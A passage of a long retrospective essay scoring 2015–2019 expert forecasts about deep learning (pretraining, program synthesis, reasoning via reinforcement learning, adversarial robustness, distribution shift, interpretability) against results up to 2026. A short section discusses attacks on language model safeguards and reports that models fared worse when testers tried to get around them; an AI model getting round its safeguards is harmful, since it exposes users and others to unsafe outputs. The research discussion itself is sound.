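Suppose, leaving aside the other words, that "it" in the example sentence scores 2 with "cube", 1 with "tea" and 0 with "dropped". The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the updated representation of "it" comes mostly from the value of "cube". The scores aren't programmed by anyone; they depend on parameters that the model learns while it is being corrected on its predictions. Each layer runs several such comparisons side by side, so a word's representation can combine different kinds of information from different places.

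Engineers can adapt a pretrained model to a task in two ways. With BERT, they continued training on a small set of labelled examples of the task. GPT-3 could often do a task without further training if the user put a few examples in the prompt. For instance, a user could type three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word. The most probable continuation was the French for the fourth word, so the model translated it.

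Bengio and colleagues give the main reason prediction worked for text long before it worked for video. A model can assign a probability to each of, say, 50,000 words, but it can't list every possible video frame. Even a tiny black-and-white frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, could take 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ forms, a number with almost 10,000 digits. A simpler network can guess each pixel and try to minimise the squared error, but if a ball might roll left or right, its best guess is a faint ball in both places.

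The 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues described most of the elements of the method that eventually succeeded. It reported that recurrent networks had become very good at predicting the next word, and it forecast that language systems would improve once they learned to attend to one part of a text at a time. But it based its case for unsupervised learning on observing the physical world, and its outlook did not suggest that a system might learn about the world by reading.

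### The panel's replies at the end of 2020

The seven people who named unsupervised learning, two of them in a joint reply, were right about the direction and the date. By the end of 2020 it was the basis of the leading language systems and had begun to work for images. One unsupervised method, contrastive learning, trains a network to give similar outputs for two crops of the same photograph and different outputs for crops of different photographs. Bengio and colleagues reported excellent results with it on standard image tests, although most image systems in practical use still relied on labels.

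**Ilya Sutskever** also predicted models that could learn from "many fewer training cases". This came true if he meant the examples needed to teach a model a new task, as the translation example shows. It was false if he meant training as a whole, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion words and word fragments, far more than anyone reads in a lifetime. In 2021 Bengio and colleagues still listed the need for too many labels and trials first among deep learning's shortcomings. Sutskever's prediction of "much deeper models" was less accurate. A 152-layer image network appeared the same month, but five years later GPT-3 had 96 layers, and the most popular version of that image network had only 50. Researchers made models larger mainly by putting more weights in each layer.

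**Ian Goodfellow**, then at Google, made the most specific predictions. He expected neural networks to summarise video clips and generate short videos within five years. In 2019 DeepMind's DVD-GAN generated clips of up to 48 frames, about two seconds, so he was right about generation if that counts as a short video. Convincing clips of up to a minute came only in 2024, with OpenAI's Sora. He also expected neural networks to become the standard solution for language, and they did, well before the five years were up.

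He expected the same for robotics, but that was too optimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) judged that robots with suction grippers had become much better at picking objects from a jumble since 2018, but that learning methods had not sped up progress on robot hands with fingers. Humanoid robots do learn to dance and somersault through reinforcement learning, but according to Brooks they practise for the exact floor and walls of the performance. Brooks has founded several robotics companies and has long been sceptical of humanoids, so others might judge the field more kindly. Even so, neural networks were not the standard solution for robots in 2020.

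Goodfellow's last prediction was that neural networks would become an important tool in other sciences, for example by modelling proteins and helping to design medicines. In November 2020, a month before the deadline, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Medicines take longer to develop and test, and by then no regulator had approved one designed by a neural network. He had said only that networks "could" be used for this, so it is fair to count the prediction as correct.

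**Andrej Karpathy**, a doctoral student at Stanford who was joining OpenAI, expected systems to become bigger and more complex. Engineers would pretrain components on different datasets, plug them together like Lego bricks and train the whole system. His reply was one of the panel's best predictions of how the field would progress, because he was right about size, pretraining and fine-tuning. But language models, at least, did not become more complex in the way he expected. GPT-3 is essentially one kind of block repeated 96 times, and its diagram is simpler than those of many systems from 2015. His description fit image recognition better. One successful system of 2020 placed a transformer on top of an older image network and trained the two together to find objects in photographs.

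**Nigel Duffy** of Sentient Technologies predicted hybrid systems that would use deep learning for perception and other kinds of AI for tasks such as reasoning. AlphaGo was already such a hybrid, because programmers had written its search through possible moves by hand. In 2020 hybrids were still common in games, but the most important new systems, the language models, had no separate reasoning component. They were still poor at reasoning, so Duffy could have argued at the deadline that they needed one. That argument became much harder to make once language models learned to reason through problems themselves.

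**Koray Kavukcuoglu and Alex Graves** of DeepMind expected "learning that persists beyond individual datasets", which was the panel's best short description of what pretraining would achieve. They also expected reinforcement learning to become more prominent, and it did, though mostly in games. Finally, they expected more multimodal learning, which combines different kinds of data. OpenAI announced CLIP and DALL·E, two influential systems that connect pictures with text, on 5 January 2021, a few days after the five years ended.

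In their 2015 review, LeCun and colleagues correctly predicted that selective attention would greatly improve language processing, but they expected it to work inside recurrent networks, which the transformer replaced. In vision, they expected much of the progress to come from systems that used reinforcement learning to select which parts of an image to process. This never became a main approach. They thought reinforcement learning would be necessary because selecting a single part is an all-or-nothing decision that provides no useful gradient. Transformers avoid this problem by taking a weighted average over all positions, and backpropagation can adjust the weights directly.

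### Adversarial networks, capsules, meta-learning and video

Later panels named particular methods more often, and those forecasts turned out to be less accurate. In the KDnuggets panel of December 2017, Sebastian Raschka expected generative adversarial networks (GANs) and capsules to solve many more exciting problems in 2018.

A GAN trains two networks against each other. The first, the generator, turns random numbers into a picture, and the second learns to tell these pictures from real photographs. Training uses the second network's gradient to make the generator's pictures more convincing. Raschka was right that GANs would do well in the short run. Bengio and colleagues credit GANs with impressive image synthesis but found them tricky to train. But from about 2022, most image generators used diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps.

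Geoffrey Hinton proposed capsules for image recognition. A capsule outputs several numbers, rather than the single number an ordinary unit outputs, to describe an object and properties such as its position and orientation. Hinton and his co-authors still listed capsules as a promising direction in 2021, but they never became a standard method. The basic idea had some success in transformers, which also represent each element by a list of numbers.

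Raschka's (2025) annual review of the field, *The State Of LLMs 2025*, concentrated on large language models and put reasoning first, which shows how far attention had moved.

Hugo Larochelle of Google chose meta-learning, or learning to learn. A researcher might train a network on thousands of small tasks, in each of which it must tell five kinds of object apart after seeing one picture of each. Because the objects keep changing, the network can do well only by becoming good at learning new ones. Larochelle hardly made a forecast, since he said only that he was excited by this work and would follow it closely. He was right to pick the problem of learning from a few examples, but GPT-3 learned to do this without anyone designing such tasks. Ordinary text contains many lists, glossaries and exercises that begin with examples and then continue the pattern.

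In RE•WORK's January 2017 panel, Chelsea Finn predicted that systems would soon learn from fewer examples, and she expected them to keep learning from new experience. Language models in 2026 can use notes and long conversations, but they mostly do not update their weights while people use them. Brooks thinks they will probably need both a memory for past events and continuous updating to follow a person's life over time.

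In the same panel, Roland Memisevic of the company Twenty Billion Neurons predicted that video would lead to better language systems within three years. He argued, plausibly, that a system could learn from video that the world is three-dimensional, that objects persist when they are out of sight, and that things fall, and that this understanding would help it connect words to what they refer to. His company worked on video, so he also had a commercial interest in the idea.

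By January 2020 almost the opposite had happened. BERT and GPT-2 had made great progress in language from text alone, while video prediction remained largely unsolved. Memisevic had assumed that a system must understand the physical world before it could use language well, but people had written so much about the physical world that a model could learn a great deal about it from text. He was more accurate about a later step, when he expected better language abilities to make other systems easier to train. CLIP did learn to recognise pictures from their captions.

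Neil Lawrence, also on that panel, made the best forecast of the route. For small datasets, he expected interesting work on "model repurposing", the reuse of pretrained networks. BERT, a general-purpose model for this kind of reuse, arrived less than two years later. Lawrence underestimated how important reuse would be. He described it as a solution for people with little data, but soon nearly everyone working on language started from a pretrained model. Brundage had expected an impressive result in transfer learning even sooner, by the end of 2017.

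### Chollet's program-like models

In a May 2017 essay on the Keras blog, François Chollet argued that deep networks recognise patterns and so cope only with situations close to their training data. He thought future models would need to work more like computer programs to reason and to handle truly new situations.

Chollet started from the recurrent network, which applies the same calculation to each word in turn, in a loop that the network cannot change. He imagined a network that could also create variables, choose between branches, sort lists and store information on a disk. It would combine these exact operations with ordinary layers for intuition and pattern recognition. He expected a wave of interest within a few years in program synthesis, which searches automatically for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs.

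Backpropagation could not train such a model on its own. Suppose a program follows one branch if x is above 0.5 and another if it is below. When x rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the output does not change, so the gradient is zero even if raising x above 0.5 would improve the result. Chollet thought the solution would involve evolutionary search, certain kinds of reinforcement learning or other methods that do not need such gradients. He also predicted that computers would design the networks and assemble new models from a shared library of reusable parts.

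**Code-writing models.** Chollet was right that programs would become a central output of machine learning. OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on code, came out in 2021, four years after his essay. But he expected generating networks with built-in loops and branches to be "far more tractable and useful than directly generating source code", and source code proved easier to generate. He did not consider that programmers had already published enormous amounts of it, and that the method for predicting the next word would work on it almost unchanged because code is text. Nobody had a comparable collection of networks with loops and branches for a model to learn from.

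**Tool use.** A language model that runs a calculation in Python or searches a database combines pattern recognition with exact operations. This is close to the mixture Chollet described, and it is the strongest evidence in his favour. However, he expected the exact operations to be parts of the model, which would learn the whole arrangement with little or no human help. In practice, the network is still made of ordinary layers and calls external programs, many of them written by people.

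**Reasoning.** As Raschka recounts, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025, with a model called R1, that reinforcement learning can develop reasoning-like behaviour in a language model. In a simplified version of the method, the model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem and a program checks the answers. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Each attempt then gets a score:

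score = reward − average reward of the group

If a correct attempt earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, and one of four attempts is correct, the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives the correct attempt a score of 0.75 and the others −0.25 each. Training makes the words in the correct attempt more probable and the words in the others less probable, in proportion to these scores. The checking program does not need a gradient, because the method uses only its output.

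Chollet was partly right, since he had named reinforcement learning as one way to train systems that backpropagation could not handle alone. But backpropagation still calculates how to change every weight to make an attempt more or less probable. The model also gained something like the flexible loop he wanted, without any new kind of layer. It adds each word it writes to its input for the next, and it can write a long or short solution depending on the problem.

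The prediction about automatic design seemed right at first. NASNet, one of the best image networks of 2017, came from an automated search. But a human-designed network with more training data beat it the following year, and people also designed the transformer. Developers generally reuse one large pretrained model for many tasks instead of the predicted shared library of parts.

Chollet was right that systems would have to reason, write programs and use exact operations. He mainly underestimated how much of this an ordinary network could learn from text and, later, from reinforcement learning.

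### A new technique every decade

By 2019 some people expected a much larger change than new layers or training methods. The journalist Karen Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, reported a historical argument from Pedro Domingos, the University of Washington professor who had been unimpressed by AlphaGo Zero. Domingos said that different ideas compete in every decade until "a switch flips" and researchers converge on one of them. Hao's article gives the sequence as follows:

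| Period | Leading technique |
|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks |
| 1970s | Symbolic approaches, which manipulate logical statements |
| 1980s | Knowledge-based systems, which apply rules written by experts |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks, which calculate with probabilities |
| 2000s | Support vector machines, which find the best boundary between categories |
| 2010s | Neural networks |

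Domingos saw no reason for the 2020s to be different, so he thought the era of deep learning might soon end. He did not claim to know what would replace it.

The leading technique changed at all five transitions between decades in the table, but this is weaker evidence of another change than it appears. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of changes and two to the number of opportunities, gives a 6/7 chance, or 86%, that the technique would change again. The rule assumes that every past transition was a comparable case and that nothing else is known about the next one, and neither assumption was true here.

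Hao's own data did not clearly support the table. She had counted the words in the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in the artificial intelligence section of a large preprint server. The section began in 1993, so she could not test the table's earlier periods. For the 1990s and 2000s, she described "steady competition" between several methods, with no single winner. The words that declined most, such as "logic" and "rule", belonged to knowledge-based systems. The count therefore showed two clear shifts, one to machine learning and another to neural networks, which were still gaining share when the data ended in November 2018.

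A forecaster who also asked why each earlier technique had lost its lead would have had less reason to expect deep learning to lose its own. According to Hao, researchers abandoned knowledge-based systems because a useful one needed too many handwritten rules, and the cost of adding them slowed the work. Deep learning had no such problem in 2019. Scaling laws suggested that it would keep improving with more data and computing power, and pretraining on text had just given it far more data.

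It is also unclear how much a technique has to change before it counts as a new one. The leading systems of 2026 differ greatly from those of 2015, using transformers instead of recurrent networks and learning first from unlabelled text. If these count as new techniques, the pattern continued. But Domingos was talking about the end of deep learning, and all of these systems are deep neural networks. A replacement could still arrive in the three years left in the decade, but it would have to lead the field soon for the 2020s to count as its decade.

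Hao's word count was a better guide than the list of decades. It showed a rapid rise in papers on reinforcement learning, which she traced to AlphaGo. Reinforcement learning later became important for training language models to reason. Extending the existing trends would have correctly predicted more neural networks and more reinforcement learning.

### Brooks's "next big thing"

Rodney Brooks also reasoned from the history of AI, but he gave dates. On 1 January 2018 he predicted that the "generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" would emerge no earlier than 2023 and no later than 2027 (reprinted with his original comments in Brooks 2019). He added that someone was already working on it and that papers about it already existed. He expected many ideas to be called the next big thing before 2023, but thought none of those claims would prove right.

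He reasoned that there had always been a next big thing. By his count, neural networks had already been it three times, and he listed reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference among the others. He refused to guess which idea would be next. When a reader asked in 2019 which papers he had in mind, he answered that researchers publish tens of thousands a year and that nobody could tell which line of work would succeed.

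His standard changed in his later reviews. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) considered transformers, large pretrained models and unsupervised learning as candidates, but complained that all three derived from deep learning. He wrote that if that was all he got, he would be "terribly disappointed" and would probably have to give himself "a bad grade". A year later he thought the winner might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules.

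In January 2024 Brooks claimed that his prediction had been right. He said that the next big thing was large language models, which had arrived in 2023, and that the key paper was the one that introduced the transformer in 2017. He admitted to some luck with both dates. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) agreed with him, and Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, treated the matter as settled.

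His prediction came true only if the words "beyond deep learning" are ignored, because language models are deep neural networks. He had said in 2022 that a winner of this kind would disappoint him. Read as written, the prediction is still unfulfilled, with a year left. If language models are accepted anyway, his comment about early claims was wrong, because they were already a candidate for the title in 2022 and later succeeded. He wrote that year that there was "something going on there" but nothing as important as people imagined.

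Brooks still deserves some credit for expecting in 2018 that one development would dominate AI in the mid-2020s, as one did. In his most recent account, he says he was forecasting how fast research ideas and excitement spread, and he answers the question of whether he saw language models coming with "No and yes". That is a fair description, because a reader in 2018 could have learned from his forecast roughly when to expect a big change, but would have looked for it outside deep learning.

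Brooks has since predicted that academic researchers will explore systems that go well beyond the simple units used since the 1960s. He expects them to have several promising candidates to succeed today's networks by 2036, but no clear winner.

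## Predictions of a turn toward robustness

Other practitioners expected researchers to make existing networks more robust, so that they would keep working when someone altered their inputs or when the data differed from their training data. Deep networks were known to do poorly in both cases. In panels published between January 2017 and December 2018, three respondents predicted progress on these problems or more trouble from them.

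### Altered images and unfamiliar data

In 2013 researchers noticed that a tiny, carefully chosen change to an image could make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence. They called the altered image an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the best-known case, in which a network gave a picture a 57.7% probability of showing a panda. After a change that people could not see, it gave the picture a 99.3% probability of showing a gibbon.

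In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the way networks add up large numbers of weighted inputs. Suppose a unit adds up 3,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 1 or −1. Changing one pixel by 0.01 changes the total by 0.01, but changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total raises it by 30. The picture looks the same, but the unit's output is very different.

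To measure the problem, researchers need to say how small a change has to be. The usual definition, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, treats both images as lists of numbers and measures the distance between them. With x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and ε for the largest distance allowed,

worst-case error = share of test images x for which at least one x′ within distance ε gets a wrong answer

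A network that misclassifies 5 of 100 unaltered test images has an ordinary error of 5%. If permitted changes to the images could make it misclassify another 35, its worst-case error is 40%. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers run a standard set of attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. The true worst-case error may therefore be higher than the published figure.

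*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) called the gap between people and machines on adversarial images "astonishingly large". An attacker could often reduce a system's accuracy from superhuman to the level of random guessing. People also seem to fall for some altered images, though, when they have very little time to look.

The other problem, distribution shift, can arise without an attacker. It is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. For example, a network that learned to recognise cows from photographs taken in pastures may rely partly on the grass, and so fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Even small shifts mattered. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set by nearly the same procedure as the original, and every model they tested lost accuracy on the new version.

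### What Kingma, Rohrer and Lipton predicted

None of the twelve replies in RE•WORK's December 2015 panel, *Deep Learning Experts Discuss the Next 5 Years*, mentioned robustness. Ian Goodfellow, whose paper on adversarial examples had come out a year earlier, instead listed new things he expected networks to do.

In RE•WORK's next panel, Durk Kingma said that 2017 would probably bring theoretical advances "improving robustness and sample efficiency". Better sample efficiency means that systems need fewer examples.

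A year later Brandon Rohrer, a data scientist at Facebook, told KDnuggets that AI's achievements remained "narrow and brittle", citing the fact that changing a single pixel could make a leading image classifier fail. He predicted that 2018 would bring "more general and robust AI solutions into the limelight", and he seems to have expected them from the groups that large technology companies had set up to work on general AI.

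Zachary Lipton, also writing for KDnuggets, made the gloomy forecast that 2019 would bring a "reckoning" over patterns that do not last. He added that supervised models don't show what will happen if someone intervenes, and that a system can destroy the patterns it relies on. If a lender's model favours applicants with a certain kind of bank account, for instance, more people will open one, including people who can't repay a loan. Lipton expected that within a year many more companies would scrap machine learning projects or get into trouble over such limits. He also expected "a bit of a shift" among the field's more creative researchers, away from leaderboards and toward combining neural networks with causal reasoning.

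None of the predictions included a number, and Lipton's prediction of a "bit of a shift" would be hard to disprove. The underlying problems are easier to check because researchers have measured both for years.

### Worst-case accuracy on altered images

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as "frog" and "truck". An attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the range.

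The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered images with the correct labels to the training data. Aleksander Madry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an influential version in June 2017, so an advance of the kind Kingma expected came within the year. In a later, stricter test, the group's model classified about 44% of the images correctly in the worst case.

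Many other defences turned out to be much weaker than their inventors had thought. RobustBench, which retests published defences with the same attacks, began because it was still unclear which methods worked after more than 3,000 papers on the subject. A copy of its leaderboard on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website lists 59.5% accuracy under attack for a 2019 model trained with extra unlabelled images.

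*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest accuracy under attack on the leaderboard was 75.3%, for a model from 2024, so the worst-case error had fallen from about 56% to 25% in seven years. This is real progress, but ImageNet's ordinary error fell faster, halving in the three years after AlexNet, and a model that an attacker can fool on a quarter of its images is hardly secure.

Robustness also reduced accuracy on ordinary images. The 2024 model classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best model without such a defence, so it made almost 13 times as many mistakes on them. Some of that difference comes from older network designs. When Bunzel compared the robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate.

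On ImageNet the permitted changes are half as large. Thirty robust models averaged 73.1% on unaltered images and 46.7% on altered ones. As Bunzel points out, most papers on robust models leave out the comparison with an ordinary model, so a company can't tell whether the defence would lower its accuracy by 2 points or 10. A company that does not expect attacks has little reason to accept either loss.

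None of the 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 list is newer than 2024. This may mean researchers lost interest before solving the problem, since many had moved on to language models.

Kingma's modest forecast was correct, because the theory advanced in 2017 and the defences improved. Rohrer's was too optimistic for 2018, since even a network with one of the better defences of 2019 could give wrong answers on about 40% of tiny photographs.

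### The same problem in language models

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to small image changes as "largely unsolved to this day" and argue that the equivalent problem in language models is worse. With images, researchers can state exactly what an attacker may change and what counts as a wrong answer. A language model accepts any text, so there is no natural equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image, and whether an answer is harmful often depends on context.

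Defences are hard to test. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and its mistakes can make a defence look better than it is. They also have to measure whether the defended model is still useful, since a model could avoid harmful answers by refusing every request. Companies change their models without notice, so a researcher may be unable to repeat an earlier experiment.

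Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress. Their strongest evidence shows that nobody can reliably measure how much the defences have improved, though they may have improved.

AI models' safeguards were still incomplete in 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on the AILuminate safety benchmark under normal use, but every model did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards.

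### Unfamiliar images and the effect of broader data

Progress on distribution shift was much faster, at least for images, but it came mostly from an unexpected source. Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). Better models tend to score higher on every set of images, so the researchers had to distinguish robustness from general quality. They used a measure called effective robustness:

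effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from the model's ImageNet score

For example, based on the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, an ordinary model that scores 76.2% on ImageNet should score 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4% on their new photographs. If a model with that ImageNet score gets 67% instead, its effective robustness is 2.6 points.

Most methods designed to improve robustness gave no benefit on photographs that differed naturally from the training images. Learning to cope with artificial changes, such as added blur or noise, rarely helped with real ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases. Even then, the models did much worse on new images than on familiar ones.

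The gap narrowed sharply in January 2021 with OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the best match. It had not trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures, yet one version equalled the accuracy of ResNet-101, a standard network that had. OpenAI then compared the two on less familiar images:

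| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet test | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs from Recht and colleagues | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs that had fooled a similar standard network | 2.7% | 77.1% |

ResNet-101 scored almost exactly what the fitted line predicts on the new photographs, and CLIP scored 5.7 points higher. CLIP's advantage was 35 points or more on the other four sets. Its advantage in the last row is exaggerated because the people who built that test picked photographs that a close relative of ResNet-101 got wrong.

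CLIP differed from ResNet-101 in more than its data, but Fang and colleagues (2022) later found through experiments that most of the gain came from the variety of its training images. A collection of 400 million web images probably contains plenty of sketches and cartoons. If so, CLIP improved mainly because it had seen more kinds of images, rather than because it had learned to handle unfamiliar ones. That solves the practical problem of classifying sketches, but is less reassuring about images that are rare on the web.

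OpenAI also found that fitting CLIP to ImageNet's pictures and labels raised its ImageNet score by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, while its average accuracy on the less familiar sets fell slightly. A researcher who looked only at the ImageNet score would have counted this as a large improvement, so Lipton had good reason to distrust leaderboards.

Rohrer's pairing of "general" and "robust" fits this case well, because the more general model was also the more robust one, but his prediction was about two years too early. On the same panel as Lipton, Anima Anandkumar expected advanced simulators to help AI cope with new situations. In image recognition, ordinary pictures from the web helped models do this instead.

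### Lipton's causal methods and failed projects

Some researchers turned to causal ideas in 2019, as Lipton expected. That July, Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues published *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a method for finding patterns that hold across several settings. For example, if cows appear with grass in one set of photographs but not in another, and the animal's shape predicts "cow" in both, the method should make the network rely on the shape.

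The idea was influential but did not work especially well. A year later, two of the four researchers, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, compared several specialised methods for dealing with unfamiliar settings and found that ordinary training, done carefully, worked about as well. Lipton was right that creative people would work on the problem, but causal methods contributed far less to robustness than CLIP's broader data did.

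Companies seldom announce their failures, so it is hard to tell whether many more of them scrapped projects in 2019. One indirect measure is the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm or near-harm from AI. According to Stanford HAI, the yearly number of incidents stayed below 100 until 2022, then rose to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These figures give no sign of widespread failures in 2019, but the database would not include scrapped projects that harmed nobody. The later rise could reflect wider use of AI as much as worse failures.

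### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Current models can still be brittle in a more everyday sense, by answering a question correctly once and then getting it or a close variant wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four. Those within a group differ in names, word order or details of the picture, but have the same task and difficulty.

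They asked each model every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that it answers all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all. For one question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. One mistake in six tries gives 5 ÷ 15, or one-third. The score for a group multiplies the results for its four questions, so a model that makes this single mistake and answers everything else correctly gets one-third for the whole group.

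The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their strict scores, which are inevitably lower because 16 answers have to be right, averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have given a strict score of 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions.

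Models with similar scores on a single try could also differ greatly in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the ordinary score but 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misperceiving a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed. More reasoning time helped models a lot with text but little with pictures. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

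In 2026, only about 8% of wrong answers came from answering a more familiar question than the one asked. A model might give the textbook solution to a famous riddle, which it had presumably seen many times in training, even though someone had changed the key condition. Or it might accept a false statement in the question. These errors are close to what Lipton feared from pattern matching.

The exam overstates how often models fail on ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly. This selection is less unfair to the 16 of the 18 models that came out after the questions were complete. People working alone with pen and paper also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the first questions in each group correctly. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows whether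 a typical person would beat 86% on the strict score.

Consistency is also improving quickly. The strict score rose from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for its successor, Fable 5.2, and from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But Kelly and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which the consistency of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, had improved more slowly than their accuracy. Occasional mistakes matter more for agents, since one early mistake can ruin the steps that follow.

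### How many researchers changed direction

Counts of papers are a more direct measure of researchers' attention to robustness than scores, which can improve for other reasons. CLIP, for example, became more robust mainly through broader training. Stanford HAI used keywords to count papers on "responsible AI", a broad label covering safety, fairness, privacy and explainability, among those accepted at six leading AI conferences. The total rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025.

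| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 213 | 186 | 248 |

There is no separate count for robustness. The closest category is security and safety, which also covers a good deal of other work. It had 162 papers in 2019, grew by only 70% by 2023, and then more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. The surge therefore came well after the years that Kingma, Rohrer and Lipton were writing about, and after ChatGPT had introduced the public to language models. Papers on transparency and explainability, which include work on interpretability, hardly increased over the same two years.

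These figures overstate the change because the conferences were growing. At the four general conferences, responsible AI made up about 8% of accepted papers in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. Far more people were working on these problems than before, but the field as a whole had not turned toward them.

Leaderboards also remained important. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish their models' scores on tests of ability, while few report results on tests of safety, fairness or similar qualities. Lipton had expected only the more creative researchers to look beyond leaderboards, so his forecast was not plainly wrong.

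## Predictions that interpretability would become central

Many practitioners expected interpretability, a subject that RE•WORK's 2015 panel had ignored, to become central to deep learning. One reason was that a system that sometimes fails is less dangerous if people can see how it reached its answer and catch the mistake. The other reason was commercial. They were sure that hospitals, courts and banks would refuse to rely on decisions that nobody could explain, which would keep unexplained models out of serious work.

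### Explanation as a condition of use

Neil Lawrence applied this argument only to health care in his January 2017 reply to RE•WORK. He added that asking for the reasons behind machines' decisions would lead people to ask harder questions about how human experts explain theirs. Georgina Cosma extended the argument to law, engineering and finance in the KDnuggets panel published at the end of that year. She wrote that a doctor has to be confident enough to trust a model's diagnosis, and that some models' decisions have to comply with the law.

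In the same panel as Cosma's appeal, the consultant Daniel Tunkelang saw explainable AI emerging as a discipline and predicted that 2018 would "amplify the pressure to shine light into the black boxes". His reasons included racism in software used for criminal sentencing and the manipulation of social media feeds.

Others thought opacity would hold the whole technology back. *Beyond the Black Box* (2017), a session at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, warned that opacity "could delay the widespread uptake" of machine learning if public acceptance depended on understanding. Gunning (2017), who ran a programme on the subject at DARPA, the US military's research agency, wrote in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that AI's inability to explain itself would limit its effectiveness.

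European law seemed to be moving the same way. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people rights over decisions that computers make about them. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that it would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter and two colleagues replied that it would not, because the word "explanation" appeared only in a non-binding introductory passage. The binding articles required "meaningful information about the logic involved", which might mean a general description of the system rather than the reasons for a particular decision.

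### Lipton's objection and the NIPS debate

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton doubted that people who demanded interpretability were all asking for the same thing, and wrote that the word had "no formal technical meaning". Some researchers called a model interpretable if a person could work through its calculations by hand, and others if each of its parts had an intuitive meaning. Simple models do not automatically meet either standard. A decision tree with thousands of branches can be harder to follow than a small neural network. A weight in a linear model can also mislead. For example, vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes the patient's age.

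Lipton distinguished understanding how a model works from explaining its output afterwards. People give useful reasons for their decisions without knowing what their neurons did, so an explanation can help without describing the mechanism. But he saw no obvious way to prove that an explanation required by law was correct "and not merely appeasing".

In a debate at the NIPS conference in December 2017, Rich Caruana of Microsoft argued that machine learning needed interpretability, and Yann LeCun argued that it did not. A reader summarised their arguments in a comment on *now andy hear one* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. LeCun's main point was that testing is what matters in the end. Drug companies test in stages, beginning with animals, and stop a trial if too many patients die. Doctors had used aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana replied that people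 can find some faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results.

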